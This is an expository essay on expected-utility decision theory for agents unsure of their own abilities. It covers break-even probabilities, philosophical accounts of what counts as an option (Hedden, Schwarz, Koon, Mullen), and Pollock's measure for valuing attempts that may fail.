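# Choosing a strategy by expected utility when the agent must also judge its own abilities

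## The selection rule and its assumptions

Expected utility theory is the standard account of how to choose when results are uncertain. An agent (a person, an organisation or a machine that can weigh alternatives and act on them) gives each possible result a probability and a number for how much it wants that result. It then prefers the alternative with the highest probability-weighted average of these numbers. Economists have used the theory to describe how people choose, and philosophers have used it to work out how people should choose. It is also the default theory of rationality in artificial intelligence (Ortega, Braun and colleagues, 2015, *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*). Most presentations place the uncertainty outside the agent, in the weather or a coin toss, but an agent considering a difficult task may also be uncertain whether it can do it.

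### Expected utility

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* illustrates the theory with a walker who must decide whether to carry an umbrella. Suppose she thinks rain 60% likely. Staying dry but burdened with the umbrella is worth 5 to her in any weather, staying dry with her hands free is worth 10, and getting wet is worth 0. Taking the umbrella then has an expected utility of 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 5 = 5, and leaving it at home has one of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4. She should take it. For any act A with possible outcomes o,

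EU(A) = Σ_o P_A(o) · U(o),

where U(o) is the utility of the outcome and P_A(o) is its probability on the supposition that the agent does A.

Decision theorists usually read the probabilities as credences, or degrees of belief. Here, 0.6 is the walker's confidence that it will rain, and another reasonable person with the same forecast might settle on 0.5. Utility, on the usual modern reading, measures preference, which need not be selfish or about money. Someone who would rather give a sum to charity than spend it on dinners assigns the gift the higher utility.

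The choice depends on the relative distances between the utilities, not just their order. If the walker valued the same three outcomes at 4, 8 and 2, she would rank them as before, but leaving the umbrella would now have the higher expected utility, at 4.4 against 4 for taking it. The zero point and the unit are arbitrary, so multiplying every utility by the same positive number, or adding the same amount to each, doesn't change any choice.

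### The rule for an agent unsure of its abilities

Carrying an umbrella takes no skill. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives a more demanding example, in which a mountaineer is deciding whether to attempt a dangerous summit and the key factor is the weather. She may have good statistics for the region but doubt whether they apply to that day. A real climber would also have to consider her stamina and her skill on ice, which a weather forecast doesn't cover.

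Her plan for the ascent is a strategy, meaning a plan of action, possibly of many steps, that an agent can adopt and try to carry out. The strategies whose expected utilities she compares are her options. Her world model is her probability distribution over states of the environment and over how actions change them. Her self-model is her probability distribution over her own abilities, and so over her success at what she tries. Write w for a state of the world, c for a level of ability and S for the set of options. The selection rule is to choose the strategy s in S with the highest value of

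V(s) = Σ_{w,c} P(w,c) · EU(try s | w,c).

To compute V(s), the agent considers every pairing of a world state w with an ability level c. For each pairing, it calculates the expected utility of trying s if that pairing were the true one, Σ_o P(o | try s, w, c) · U(o), and multiplies the result by its credence in the pairing. V(s) is the sum of these products. The calculation averages over outcomes within each pairing because even a strong climber in good weather sometimes turns back. V(s) is therefore the value of attempting s, with failure included among the possible outcomes.

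### A contract that the agent may fail to complete

A work contract shows the rule at its simplest. The contract pays 1 if the agent completes the task and costs 1 if the agent accepts and then fails; declining pays 0. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, offered contracts on these terms, with stakes of one dollar, to large language models (AI systems that generate text and code). The tasks were programming problems. If a dollar counts as one unit of utility, and p is the agent's credence that it would succeed,

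EU(accept) = p · 1 + (1 − p) · (−1) = 2p − 1.

At p = 0.7 accepting is worth 0.4. At p = 0.4 it is worth −0.2, and the agent does better to decline.

The single number p already combines the world model with the self-model. Suppose the agent thinks a task is equally likely to be easy or hard, and that it is itself equally likely to be strong or weak at this kind of work. If it treats difficulty and strength as independent, each of the four pairings has a credence of 0.25. But if the task might involve an unfamiliar software library, which would make the task hard and the agent weak at it, the agent should put more of its credence on "easy and strong" and "hard and weak".

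| Task | Agent | Chance of success | Credence if independent | Credence if linked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| easy | strong | 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.4 |
| easy | weak | 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.1 |
| hard | strong | 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.1 |
| hard | weak | 0 | 0.25 | 0.4 |
| Overall chance of success, p | | | 0.525 | 0.48 |
| Value of accepting, 2p − 1 | | | 0.05 | −0.04 |

In both columns, the agent gives a credence of one half to the task being hard and one half to being weak itself. Only the correlation between the two differs, and that is enough to reverse the decision. The formula uses the joint probability P(w,c) because separate probabilities for the world and for the agent itself could not represent this correlation.

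### The break-even probability

The threshold of one half in the contract is a special case. For any strategy that either succeeds or fails, let U_success and U_fail be the utilities of the two results, and let U_out be the utility of the outside option, which is whatever the agent gets if it does not attempt the strategy. Attempting is at least as good as the outside option when

p · U_success + (1 − p) · U_fail ≥ U_out.

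Subtracting U_fail from both sides and dividing by U_success − U_fail, which is positive so long as the agent prefers success to failure, turns this into p ≥ p*, with

p* = (U_out − U_fail) / (U_success − U_fail).

This is the break-even probability, the chance of success at which the attempt is worth as much as the outside option. For the contract it is (0 + 1) / (1 + 1) = 1/2. A penalty of 3 instead of 1 would raise it to 3/4, and so would a payment of 0.5 for declining. p* is above 1 if the outside option is better than success, and below 0 if it is worse than failure. In both cases, the agent's opinion of its abilities has no effect on the choice.

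The quantities in the formula are utilities, and money is a rough substitute for them. Daniel Bernoulli pointed out in 1738 that a rich man might sensibly pay 9,000 ducats for an even chance of 20,000, while a pauper would be foolish to. An agent that minds losing a dollar twice as much as it values gaining one has a break-even probability of 2/3 for the same contract, so it would be right to decline at p = 0.6.

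Rearranging the same terms gives the amount at stake in the decision:

EU(try s) − U_out = (p − p*) · (U_success − U_fail).

A mistaken estimate of p therefore lowers the agent's expected payoff only if the estimate and the true value fall on opposite sides of p*. An agent that believes its chance of success is 0.95 when it is actually 0.6 makes a large error but still correctly accepts the contract. An agent that believes its chance is 0.7 when it is actually 0.4 also accepts, and loses an average of 0.2 per contract.

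Barkan and colleagues tested self-knowledge stringently by selecting contracts so that each model had a 50% chance of being able to solve the task. Accepting every contract therefore earns nothing on average, as does declining every contract. An agent that could tell in advance which tasks it would solve would accept only those and earn an average of 0.5 per contract, or 4.5 over the nine contracts in each trial. Knowing its overall success rate doesn't help the agent, because that rate equals the break-even probability, so it has to distinguish the tasks it can solve from those it can't.

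### Where the rule comes from

The break-even probability was used earlier to measure utility. Frank Ramsey suggested the method in 1926, and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern built a theory on it in 1944. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone prefers a holiday in Cardiff to one in Bangkok, and Bangkok to Amsterdam. To measure her utility for Bangkok, we find the chance of Cardiff at which she is indifferent between a certain trip to Bangkok and a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam. If that chance is 3/4, and Amsterdam counts as 0 and Cardiff as 1, then Bangkok has a utility of 3/4. The agent with the contract works in the other direction, calculating the break-even probability from utilities it already has.

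Von Neumann and Morgenstern imposed four conditions on an agent's preferences between lotteries. First, the agent can compare any two lotteries. Second, if it likes B at least as much as A, and C at least as much as B, it likes C at least as much as A. Third, for any three lotteries ranked in order, some mixture of the best and the worst is exactly as good to the agent as the middle one. Fourth, mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, does not change which of the two it prefers. They proved that an agent's preferences meet these conditions if and only if the agent can be represented as maximising the expected value of some utility function. The theory gives the probabilities for every lottery, and the agent needs no skill to collect a prize, so the question of its ability does not arise.

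Leonard Savage (1972), in *Foundations of Statistics*, first published in 1954, derived the agent's probabilities instead of taking them as given. His theory starts with states of the world, each a description "leaving no relevant aspect undescribed", and treats an act as a function that assigns an outcome to every state. If an agent's preferences over acts satisfy his axioms, they yield both a utility function and the agent's probabilities. The value of an act f is then Σ_i u(f(s_i)) · P(s_i), where the s_i are the states. Savage's examples of uncertainty range from whether an egg is rotten to the whole past and future of the universe, and his definition allows a state to include the person's own skill. The selection rule above is in effect Savage's formula with each state split into two parts, w and c, and with outcomes that can still depend on chance once both parts are fixed.

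Yet the usual way of setting up a decision problem does not allow that division. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes states as things outside the decision-maker's control and adopts the convention that no state rules out performing any act. Savage's theorem also requires preferences over every function from states to outcomes. Those functions include an "act" that nobody could choose, one that results in a miserable wet stroll whether or not it rains, so the set of acts cannot also serve as a list of what the agent is able to do.

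Richard Jeffrey, in *The Logic of Decision* (1965), treated acts, states and outcomes as propositions. The desirability of a proposition A is Σ_i Des(A_i) · P(A_i | A), where the A_i are the different ways A can come true. Acts are the propositions that are, in Jeffrey's phrase, "within the agent's power to make true if he pleases" (quoted in Skyrms 1990). Skyrms adds that picking them out takes causal judgment. Whoever applies the theory has to supply that judgment. Herrmann (2023), in *Naturalizing Decision Theory*, counts this as a gap in Jeffrey's framework, which represents the agent's beliefs about nearly everything except how the agent identifies its own options.

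Jeffrey saw part of the difficulty. In a late section of his book, on probabilistic acts and trying, he proposed that a choice fixes only the probabilities of the various things the agent may end up doing, which makes most choices a kind of gamble on one's own conduct. Someone who decides to eat a berry from a bush may eat a blueberry, eat a poisonous berry that resembles one, or be struck by lightning first. *Objects of Choice* (Schwarz 2020) has drawn attention to this largely forgotten proposal.

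The proposal had little influence on the standard formulation. *Rational Choice and Action Omnipotence* (Pollock 2002) sets out the rule shared by von Neumann and Morgenstern, Savage and Jeffrey, which weights the utility of each outcome by its probability given that the agent performs the action. Because this calculation assumes that the agent performs the action, it leaves out the chance that the agent cannot perform it.

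### What the rule assumes

An agent can follow the selection rule exactly and still do badly, because the classical axioms require its preferences to be consistent but not its credences to be accurate. An agent that gives itself a 90% chance of success on every contract, but succeeds at half of them, is right by its own estimates to accept them all, and it earns nothing. The rule finds the best strategy actually available to the agent only if further conditions hold.

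Some of these conditions are explicit in the literature. Schwarz points out that credences and utilities do not determine what a rational agent will do unless its options are also specified. Savage acknowledges that his idealised person cannot be uncertain about any decidable mathematical proposition, so thinking takes this person no effort. Ortega and colleagues describe the corresponding procedure for a machine, which evaluates every candidate policy in turn and keeps the best. Other conditions become apparent only when the agent has a model of itself. The full list follows.

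- The agent knows its options, so that S contains every strategy open to it.
- The agent can perform every option in S (Pollock's "action omnipotence"), or, where the option is an attempt, can at least make the attempt.
- The agent's beliefs about the world and about itself form one joint probability distribution, P(w,c).
- The agent's estimates of its success are calibrated, so that it succeeds at 70% of the tasks to which it gives a 70% chance.
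- Evaluation is free, in that working out V(s) for every option uses up no time, energy or money.
- The agent can predict its own later choices, on which the value of any strategy with several steps depends.
- The agent's beliefs about itself do not change the abilities and choices that they describe.

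## Which strategies count as available

The selection rule compares the strategies in a set S, so it can't be applied until we specify what S contains. The expected utility formula can't determine this, because it applies to any proposition. *Consistency in Choice and Credence* (Hedden 2012) gives the example of the proposition that someone discovered a cure for cancer two weeks ago. Its expected utility is very high, and adding that the discoverer also put $10,000 in his bank account makes it higher still. But nobody can now cause a cure to have been discovered two weeks ago, so these expected utilities have no bearing on what anyone should do today.

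The rules of roulette list the possible bets, and Barkan and colleagues gave their models exactly two responses to each contract, but most decisions come without a list of options. To work out which options an agent has, Hedden considers what the agent ought to do in light of its own beliefs. Someone who gives a friend with a headache what she justifiably believes are painkillers does what she ought in this sense, even if the pills are rat poison. Judgments of this kind guide the agent, provide grounds for criticism, and help others predict what a rational agent will do. Hedden rejects any account of options that would prevent them from serving these purposes.

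### What the agent can in fact do

The simplest answer is that an agent's options are the things it is able to do. Jeffrey, for example, defines an act as a proposition that the agent has the power to make true. David Lewis gave a more exact version in 1981, in which the agent's options are a set of propositions about how it acts, exactly one of which must be true. The agent can make any one of them true at will, but cannot make true anything more specific.

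Hedden objects with a case he calls Raging Creek. Jane is hiking and comes to a fast creek, with water up to mid-thigh. She is able to ford it but seriously doubts that she can. She could also look for an easier crossing upstream or turn back. Suppose that reaching the other side is worth 10 to her, turning back 6, searching upstream 4, and ending up in the rapids −30. If fording the creek is an option, its expected utility is 10, because if she fords it, the probability that she ends up in the rapids is zero. Fording then has the highest expected utility however much she doubts her ability, yet it would be bizarre to call her irrational for turning back.

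Hedden then adds Twin Jane, who has the same beliefs and desires as Jane but faces a creek she cannot ford. If an agent's options are the things she is actually able to do, Jane ought to ford her creek and Twin Jane ought to turn back. Neither could work out which applied to her, and it would be odd to predict that two people in the same state of mind will immediately do different things.

Jeffrey's later wording avoids the first case. In an essay that Hedden quotes, he describes an option, to a first approximation, as a sentence the agent can be sure is true if he wishes it to be. Jane can't be sure that she will ford the creek, so fording it doesn't count as an option. Schwarz (2017), in *What are our options? (again)*, argues that Lewis's definition also avoids the first case. His example is Bob, who correctly suspects that the button in front of him is a light switch.

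| | The button is a light switch | The button is not a light switch |
|---|---|---|
| Bob presses it | A1 | A2 |
| Bob does not press it | A3 | A4 |

Bob can make A1 true by pressing the button and turning on the light. If that makes A1 an option, A3 is one too, since he can also leave the working switch alone. Lewis's options must together cover every possibility, so at least one more would have to fall within A2 or A4 or span both. In both of those the button is not a light switch, and Bob cannot make that true. A1 is therefore not an option. Fording the creek is not an option either, because the other options would have to include one in which Jane is too weak to cross.

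This defence raises a different problem. If an agent can make P true, and Q is a fact beyond its control, it can usually make "P and Q" true. Lewis's options are the most specific propositions the agent can make true, so every option would entail Q, and together they would leave out the possibilities in which Q is false. In many situations nothing would qualify as an option. As a repair, Schwarz had earlier suggested that if an option entails a non-trivial proposition that the agent regards as possible, the agent must be able to make that proposition true and able to make it false. That excludes A1, which entails that the button is a light switch. But it seems to admit the proposition that Bob presses the button if and only if it is a light switch (A1 or A4), even though his actual choice is between pressing and not pressing.

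### What the agent believes or knows it can do

If Jane's options were the things she believes she can do, her doubts would count, and fording the creek would not be an option. Twin Jane, who has the same beliefs, would have the same options. But if Twin Jane were wrongly confident that she could cross, fording the creek would be an option, and the one with the highest expected utility. It would follow that she ought to do something she cannot do. Hedden treats the principle that "ought" implies "can" as non-negotiable, because telling someone to do the impossible is poor guidance and nobody deserves criticism for failing to do it.

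Belief is also too weak a test. Mullen (2018), in *Options for Decision Theory*, imagines two levers, a and b, that each deliver $100 when pulled. Lever b sometimes jams. If pulling a and pulling b are both options, they have the same expected utility, because supposing that the agent pulls b rules out a jam. The agent would then be permitted to choose b, but choosing b is a mistake even if the chance of a jam is only 1%. Mullen concludes that an act is an option only if the agent is certain it can perform it. He makes an exception for doubts that affect all the options alike, such as the possibility of a heart attack in the next few seconds, because these do not change the ranking.

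Options could instead be the things the agent knows it can do. Knowledge requires truth, so this rules out instructions to do the impossible. But if Jane knows that she can ford the creek, and Twin Jane is equally confident but wrong, they again have different options despite having the same beliefs and desires. Twin Jane cannot tell that fording the creek is not one of her options.

Another of Mullen's cases shows how bad the resulting advice can be. An agent can pull lever a or lever b, but not lever c. She is certain she can pull b and c, and certain she can't pull a. Pulling a or c would be great, and pulling b would be terrible. Lever b is the only one she is correctly certain she can pull, so on this view it is her only option and she ought to pull it, even though she believes she can pull c and actually can pull a.

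### Decisions as options

Hedden draws three requirements from these failures:

- The agent is able to do whatever is an option for it.
- The agent believes that it is able to do it.
- Agents with the same beliefs and desires have the same options.

He proposes that only decisions meet all three. An agent's options at a given moment are the propositions of the form "the agent now decides to do such-and-such" that it can make true. He takes each to cover everything the agent decides at that moment, so no two can be true together. On this view, a strategy of many steps is never an option, although the decision to adopt it can be.

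Jane should therefore evaluate the decision to ford the creek. If her credence that she would get across is 0.6, that decision has an expected utility of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−30) = −6, so turning back is better, with a utility of 6. The two options are equally good when her credence is (6 + 30) / (10 + 30) = 0.9. The same numbers apply to Twin Jane, whatever her actual strength.

Whether decisions meet the requirements depends on what an agent needs to be able to make one. Hedden illustrates his case with Michael Bratman's view that people can decide on anything unless they believe the decision would be ineffective. Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle supports this view. Someone offers you a large sum if you decide now to drink a toxin in an hour that would make you temporarily ill. You keep the money even if you never drink the toxin. If you expect to change your mind, it seems you can't make the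 decision, however much you want the money. On Bratman's view, an agent's beliefs determine which decisions it can make, so Jane and Twin Jane can make the same ones. Hedden argues that other plausible views, which add a role for the agent's desires, give the same result.

The proposal also takes account of the bad consequences of deciding itself. In another of Hedden's examples, you would like to skip church, but you believe that God punishes people who decide to skip it and spares those who oversleep. Staying at home may have a high expected utility if you would probably do so by oversleeping, but deciding to stay at home has a low one. Hedden also uses the proposal to resolve Chisholm's paradox, which concerns agents who doubt their future self-control. Pollock, among others, criticizes treating decisions as options.

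### Agents that cannot make a decision

An agent can also be wrong about what it is able to decide. Mullen points out that a smoker may be certain he can decide to quit, unaware that his addiction prevents him from making that decision. Phobias and deep aversions can have the same effect.

Philosophers usually discuss a tidier kind of case, derived from a 1969 paper by Harry Frankfurt. A demon monitors someone's brain and will strike him down if he is about to make a particular decision. If he never comes close to making it, the demon does nothing, and he has no sign of its presence. Yet he seems unable to make that decision, so his mental state alone does not determine which decisions he can make.

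Hedden replies that the demands of rationality do not apply to an agent in the demon's power. If the demon blocks the decision that looks best, the agent is not obliged to make it, because he can't. All the other decisions look worse, so he isn't obliged to make any of them either, and there is nothing he ought to do.

Koon (2020), in *Options Must Be External*, finds this too lenient. In Koon's example, a man with some savings can invest them, spend them on lottery tickets or jump into a woodchipper. A guardian angel will intervene only if he is about to choose the woodchipper. He buys the tickets. The woodchipper was never a real option, but that does not excuse him for wasting his money. Hedden later restricted his reply to cases in which the demon blocks the option that looks best. Koon answers that if an imp blocked only the investment, jumping into the woodchipper would still be a grave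 failure of rationality.

Koon then gives a more general argument that doesn't involve demons and applies whatever kind of thing options are. It uses only the ability requirement and the requirement that options depend on mental states alone.

1. For any agent at any moment, there could be a duplicate in exactly the same mental state who dies an instant later, perhaps because a bus she hasn't seen is about to hit her.
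2. Every action takes time, even making a decision, so the duplicate cannot carry out any of her apparent options.
3. By the ability requirement, she has no options.
4. If options depend only on mental states, the original agent has the same options as the duplicate, and so has none.

The argument covers every agent that needs time to act, so it implies that no such agent ever has any options. Reading "able" as general competence, which the duplicate keeps until the bus arrives, would be one way to resist the argument, but it would count too many acts as options. Mullen notes that the tennis player Andy Murray keeps his competence at serving when he is nowhere near a court, though serving is not an option for him then. If an option also requires an opportunity, one of the two requirements must be dropped.

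Koon keeps the ability requirement because without it people would be at fault for failing to cure cancer. Koon also accepts that options depend partly on the outside world. On Koon's account, an option specifies what the agent does with every muscle and mental faculty under its conscious control over a short interval, and the agent must be able to perform the whole combination. This produces an enormous number of options, but Koon expects any fully detailed account to do the same.

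Mullen instead gives up the ability requirement and changes the rule to compensate. He defines options as the actions that the agent is certain it can perform, and later narrows them to decisions. The agent ought to do "as much as she can of the best option". If someone is certain that she can pull a lever, but a demon will stop her at the last moment, she ought to try to pull it. If she can't even decide to pull it, there is nothing she ought to do. The agent's beliefs then determine its options without creating obligations it can't meet, which removes Koon's reason for insisting on the ability requirement.

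### How to describe what the agent can do

In *Objects of Choice*, Schwarz separates the acts that an agent can perform from the descriptions under which it should evaluate them. An agent can perform an act, in his sense, if some available decision would bring the act about. A decision is available if some variation in the agent's beliefs and desires would lead to it. He then proposes three conditions on options:

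- **Ability.** A proposition is an option only if the agent can make it true.
- **Cover.** For anything that the agent can make true, there is an option that would make it true if the agent chose it.
- **Maximality.** A proposition is an option only if no other option entails it.

At a junction, Cover ensures that one option leads to turning left and another to turning right. Maximality removes duplicates, so "raise a hand" is not a third option alongside "raise the left hand" and "raise the right hand".

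These conditions leave open how much a description should include. In the earlier example, the berry on the bush is a blueberry, but the person tempted by it has a credence of 0.9 that it is a poisonous tutsan berry. Suppose that eating a blueberry is worth 1 to him, eating a tutsan berry −20 and eating nothing 0. "Eat a blueberry" has an expected utility of 1, which would make it his best option. "Eat a berry from this bush" has an expected utility of 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−20) = −17.9. Both describe the same act, but the first assumes that the berry is a blueberry. A description can also include too little. "Eat something" does not distinguish eating the berry from eating a cracker out of his bag.

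These demands conflict when an agent has many similar options. Schwarz borrows Jeffrey's example of a marksman who adjusts his aim to the wind and his rifle's quality. In effect, the marksman chooses between thousands of slightly different ways of setting his joints, and Cover requires a separate option for each. But he doesn't think of his choice in those terms, and he couldn't be certain of achieving any particular setting. Describing his decision as a decision to hit the target doesn't help, because that description fits thousands of settings equally well. Schwarz therefore thinks Hedden's proposal is on the right track but cannot rely on ordinary descriptions of decisions.

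Another problem arises when the agent is mistaken about its options. Schwarz imagines an agent who believes that her options are A and B, when in fact they are A and C, and both B and C have a higher expected utility than A. A theory that respects her point of view should predict neither C, which she doesn't know is an option, nor B, which is not in her power. Twin Jane would be such an agent if she believed that her only choices were to turn back (A) or ford the creek (B), when her actual choices were to turn back or use a footbridge hidden round the next bend (C).

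Schwarz's solution draws on the way artificial intelligence researchers represent a robot's choices. A robot acts by sending commands to its motors. The command L normally moves it left, but a slippery floor or a glass wall can prevent this. Schwarz adds a proposition, L*, to the propositions to which the robot assigns probabilities. L* represents the choice of L and entails nothing about the floor, the wall or the robot's movement. The robot might think that it is 80% likely to move left given L*, and lower this to 50% when it learns that the floor may be slippery. If moving left is worth 10 and staying put is worth 0, the expected utility of choosing L falls from 8 to 5. The robot can learn these probabilities by noting which command it chose and observing what happens.

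Schwarz proposes the same model for people. Each internal state that can control a person's behaviour has its own special proposition, and these propositions are the person's options. There can be as many of them as the marksman needs. They exclude one another by stipulation, and they include no fact about the outside world that the agent might doubt. He thinks a description such as "eat a berry from this bush" is close enough in everyday cases, and that "decide to eat" can be used when failure is a serious possibility. In the selection rule, "try s" has the role of L*. The agent controls the start of the attempt, and its world model and self-model give the probabilities of what follows.

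Cover and Maximality are then easy to satisfy. To satisfy Ability, Schwarz has to restrict decision theory to agents with full control over their decisions, which excludes the demon cases. He concedes that he may also have to exclude agents who merely suspect that there is a demon. If a demon would strike just before the agent chose L*, then supposing that the agent chooses L* rules out the demon, and the danger disappears from the calculation as the rapids did for Jane.

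### When the agent is wrong about its abilities

The accounts treat an agent's mistakes differently. The table applies each account to fording the creek and to crossing a footbridge that the hiker could reach but has never thought of.

| Options are | Sure she can ford, but cannot | Can ford, but doubts it | Footbridge she has never thought of |
|---|---|---|---|
| what she can in fact do | fording is not an option | fording is an option, valued as if success were certain | an option |
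| what she believes she can do | fording is an option, though impossible | fording is not an option | not an option |
| what she knows she can do | fording is not an option, though she thinks it is | fording is not an option | not an option |
| decisions (Hedden) | deciding to ford is an option, valued too highly | deciding to ford is an option, valued with the risk of failure | depends on what it takes to be able to decide |
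| control states (Schwarz) or small movements (Koon) | starting to ford is an option, valued too highly | starting to ford is an option, valued with the risk of failure | setting off towards it is an option, valued too low |

If options are whole achievements, such as fording the creek, overconfidence changes which options the agent has or seems to have, but if they are decisions or the beginnings of attempts, an overconfident agent can have the right options and the wrong probabilities. Suppose Twin Jane has credence 0.95 that she would get across. She values the attempt at 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × (−30) = 8, prefers it to turning back, and ends up in the rapids. She has applied the rule correctly to a mistaken self-model. This is a good reason to write the rule in terms of trying, since she can then use evidence about her strength to correct the error without changing the set S.

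Unawareness is harder to treat as a mistaken probability. On Hedden's account, whether Jane can decide to use a footbridge she has never thought of depends on the theory of decisions. If people can decide on anything that they do not believe would fail, she can, because she has no beliefs about the bridge. Hedden also mentions a stricter view, which requires a belief that the decision would be effective, and on that view she can't. On Schwarz's account, she has an option that would start her walking towards the bridge, but she expects only a longer walk from it.

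Koon argues that no account can avoid this problem entirely. If an agent has no inkling of her best option, the theory cannot guide her to it, and it wrongly predicts that she will take it. It also seems unfair to blame her for missing it. Koon follows the philosopher Derek Parfit in distinguishing what an agent ought to do given her beliefs from what she ought to do given her evidence. In the first sense, something is an option only if she believes that she can do it. In the second, it is an option only if her evidence is enough that she ought to believe that she can do it. If Jane has a map in her pack that shows the bridge but has not bothered to look at it, she can be criticized in the second sense but not in the first. If she has no evidence of a bridge, she cannot be criticized in either sense.

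Better estimates of the strategies already in S do not make up for a missing one. Suppose Jane has accurate credences about fording the creek, searching upstream and turning back. The rule then correctly picks turning back, which is worth 6. If S omits crossing by the footbridge, which would have been worth 9, she loses 3, and she could not have discovered the loss by comparing the other strategies.

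## Valuing a strategy that the agent may be unable to carry out

Hedden and Schwarz handle an agent's uncertainty about its abilities by changing what counts as an option. Pollock instead keeps ordinary actions, such as going to the cinema or making coffee, as the options and changes the measure the agent uses to rank them. He arrives at his measure by testing simpler ones against counterexamples.

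### The bus strike

Suppose someone is choosing between going to a film and staying at home with a book. The film is worth 10 to him and the book 6, but he can only get to the film by bus, and he thinks there is a 50% chance that the drivers are on strike. Waiting at a bus stop for nothing is worth 0. The expected value of going to the film, supposing that he goes, is 10, because he can only go if he finds a bus. It would still be 10 if the chance of a strike were 99%. But the expected value of setting out for the film is only 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5, so he should stay at home with the book.

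The classical rule therefore gives sensible advice only under action omnipotence, when the agent can perform every action under comparison without fail. Pollock counts an action as infallibly performable when the agent has probability 1 of being able to try it and probability 1 of performing it if it tries. He considers several candidates and concludes that no action qualifies, which would rule out saving the classical rule by applying it only to infallibly performable actions.

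### Looking for an action that cannot fail

Going to a film can count as a single action even though it involves many steps, just as making coffee can. Pollock sees a continuum of actions that runs from wiggling a finger to saving the world. Most practical decisions fall in the middle of that range, so a theory of choice has to cover them.

An agent may be unable to carry out even a simple movement. Philosophers call an act basic if the agent does not perform it by performing some other act. You turn on a light by throwing a switch, and throw the switch by moving your finger, but you normally move your finger directly. Suppose someone offers you $10 for wiggling your left index finger in ten minutes, or $100 for wiggling your right one. You must choose now, and your right finger is paralysed, though the paralysis may wear off in time. The expected value of wiggling the right finger is $100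 however unlikely you are to recover, so under the classical rule you should choose it. Wiggling a finger is also not always a basic act, since you could move the paralysed finger with your other hand.

Attempts look more promising, and Pollock once thought that people can always try. If you are sure you can wiggle your left finger, trying to wiggle it is worth $10, and trying to wiggle the right one is worth $100 times the chance that it will move. Trying the right finger is therefore better if that chance is above 0.1, which is correct.

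Pollock gave up this view because of cases like the following. Someone shows you a wooden block, burns it to nothing and asks you to paint it red. You can't paint it, and Pollock thinks that nothing you could do would even count as trying. Your belief that the block is gone prevents you from trying. You still couldn't try if the person had only tricked you into thinking that it had burned. But if the block had burned and you thought it was standing in front of some paint sprayers, you could try to paint it by switching them on.

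On Pollock's account, trying to do anything complicated means starting to execute a plan for it. When the time comes, the agent may lack a plan or a material it needs, such as paint, or may not know which block in a pile is the right one. A decision always comes before the action, whether by seconds or years, so even an agent that knows its present state of mind perfectly can't be certain that it will be able to try.

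*Trying without fail* (Holguín and Lederman 2024) rejects the principle behind the burnt-block case, that nobody can try to do what they believe is impossible. Someone who is certain that a brick wall will stay up can try hard to push it over, to prove how strong it is. A teacher can try to trisect a 60-degree angle with a straightedge and compass in front of a class, knowing that it is impossible. People who are asked to lift a rock while staying still may say that they can't even try. Holguín and Lederman think these people just haven't thought of a way to try, because most people find it easy to try lifting a rock with their minds. By the same reasoning, you could try to paint the burnt block, perhaps by brushing paint over the ashes.

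Holguín and Lederman also argue that anyone who tries to try to do something thereby tries to do it. If so, trying meets the first half of Pollock's definition, because an attempt to try cannot fail. But the second half is still in doubt, because someone who falls asleep before the appointed time, or forgets, doesn't try in any sense. Their argument therefore undermines the burnt-block example but doesn't solve the problem of the delay between decision and action.

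### From the value of success to the value of an attempt

If no action is infallibly performable, the measure itself has to allow for failure. An obvious idea is to multiply the expected value of doing A by the chance of succeeding:

EV(A) · P(A | try A).

Pollock's counterexample is moving a boulder with a pry bar. The agent makes the same effort whether or not the boulder moves, and may also pull a muscle. Suppose that moving the boulder has a utility of 10, the effort has a disutility of 4, and the chance of success is 1/4. The attempt then has an expected utility of 0.25 × 10 − 4 = −1.5, so it is not worthwhile. Multiplying the utility of doing A, 10 − 4 = 6, by the chance of success gives 1.5 instead. This wrongly favors the attempt because it reduces the disutility of the effort as well as the benefit of moving the boulder.

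Using EV(try A), the expected value of the attempt, solves this problem but leaves out the chance that the attempt will never take place. In another of Pollock's examples, a player in a war game considers attacking with a particular aeroplane, which the enemy may destroy first. Calculating EV(try A) means assuming that the player makes the attempt, and so that the plane has survived.

The natural correction is to multiply by the probability of being able to try:

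EV(try A) · P(can try A).

Pollock tests this measure with small sums of money. You will get $10 whatever you do. Trying action A would certainly bring you another $10, but you have only a 50% chance of being able to try it. Trying action B would certainly bring you another $1, and you are certain that you can try it. A is clearly the better choice. But trying A leaves you with $20 and trying B leaves you with $11, so the measure gives 20 × 0.5 = 10 for A and 11 × 1 = 11 for B.

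The measure wrongly assigns a value of zero to being unable to try A, when you would still have the guaranteed $10. A payment that you receive in any case should not affect the choice, but here it does, because without the $10 the measure would give 5 for A and 1 for B, which is the correct order.

Pollock therefore counts only what the attempt adds. He subtracts the expected value of "nothing", which means performing none of the alternative actions, before multiplying by the probability of being able to try. A then scores 0.5 × (20 − 10) = 5, and B scores 1 × (11 − 10) = 1.

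One more case requires a change to the term for doing nothing. Suppose you have no money but hold a ticket in a lottery whose only prize is a $20 bill. Now consider rotating a $20 bill in your hand through 360 degrees. The rotation itself leaves you no better or worse off. But you can try it only if you have won, so the expected value of trying is $20. With Pollock's odds of one in a million, the expected value of doing nothing is close to zero, so rotating the bill seems to add almost $20.

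The error is small here only because it is multiplied by the tiny chance of winning. If you had an even chance of winning, doing nothing would be worth $10, and rotating the bill would score 0.5 × (20 − 10) = 5. That is as much as A, and more than an action certain to earn you $1. The error comes from crediting the rotation with the prize that makes it possible. To avoid this, we must also calculate the value of doing nothing on the supposition that you can try, and so have won. Doing nothing is then worth $20 as well, and the difference is zero.

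The resulting measure, written here as M, is

M(A) = P(can try A) · [EV(try A) − EV(nothing | can try A)].

| Measure | Action A | Action B | Rotating the bill, at even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| EV(try) | 20 | 11 | 20 |
| EV(try) · P(can try) | 10 | 11 | 10 |
| P(can try) · [EV(try) − EV(nothing)] | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| P(can try) · [EV(try) − EV(nothing \| can try)] | 5 | 1 | 0 |

If the agent has no chance of being able to try A, EV(try A) is undefined, and Pollock sets M(A) to zero. He calls M the "expected-utility" of the action, to distinguish it from expected value, although most writers use the two terms interchangeably.

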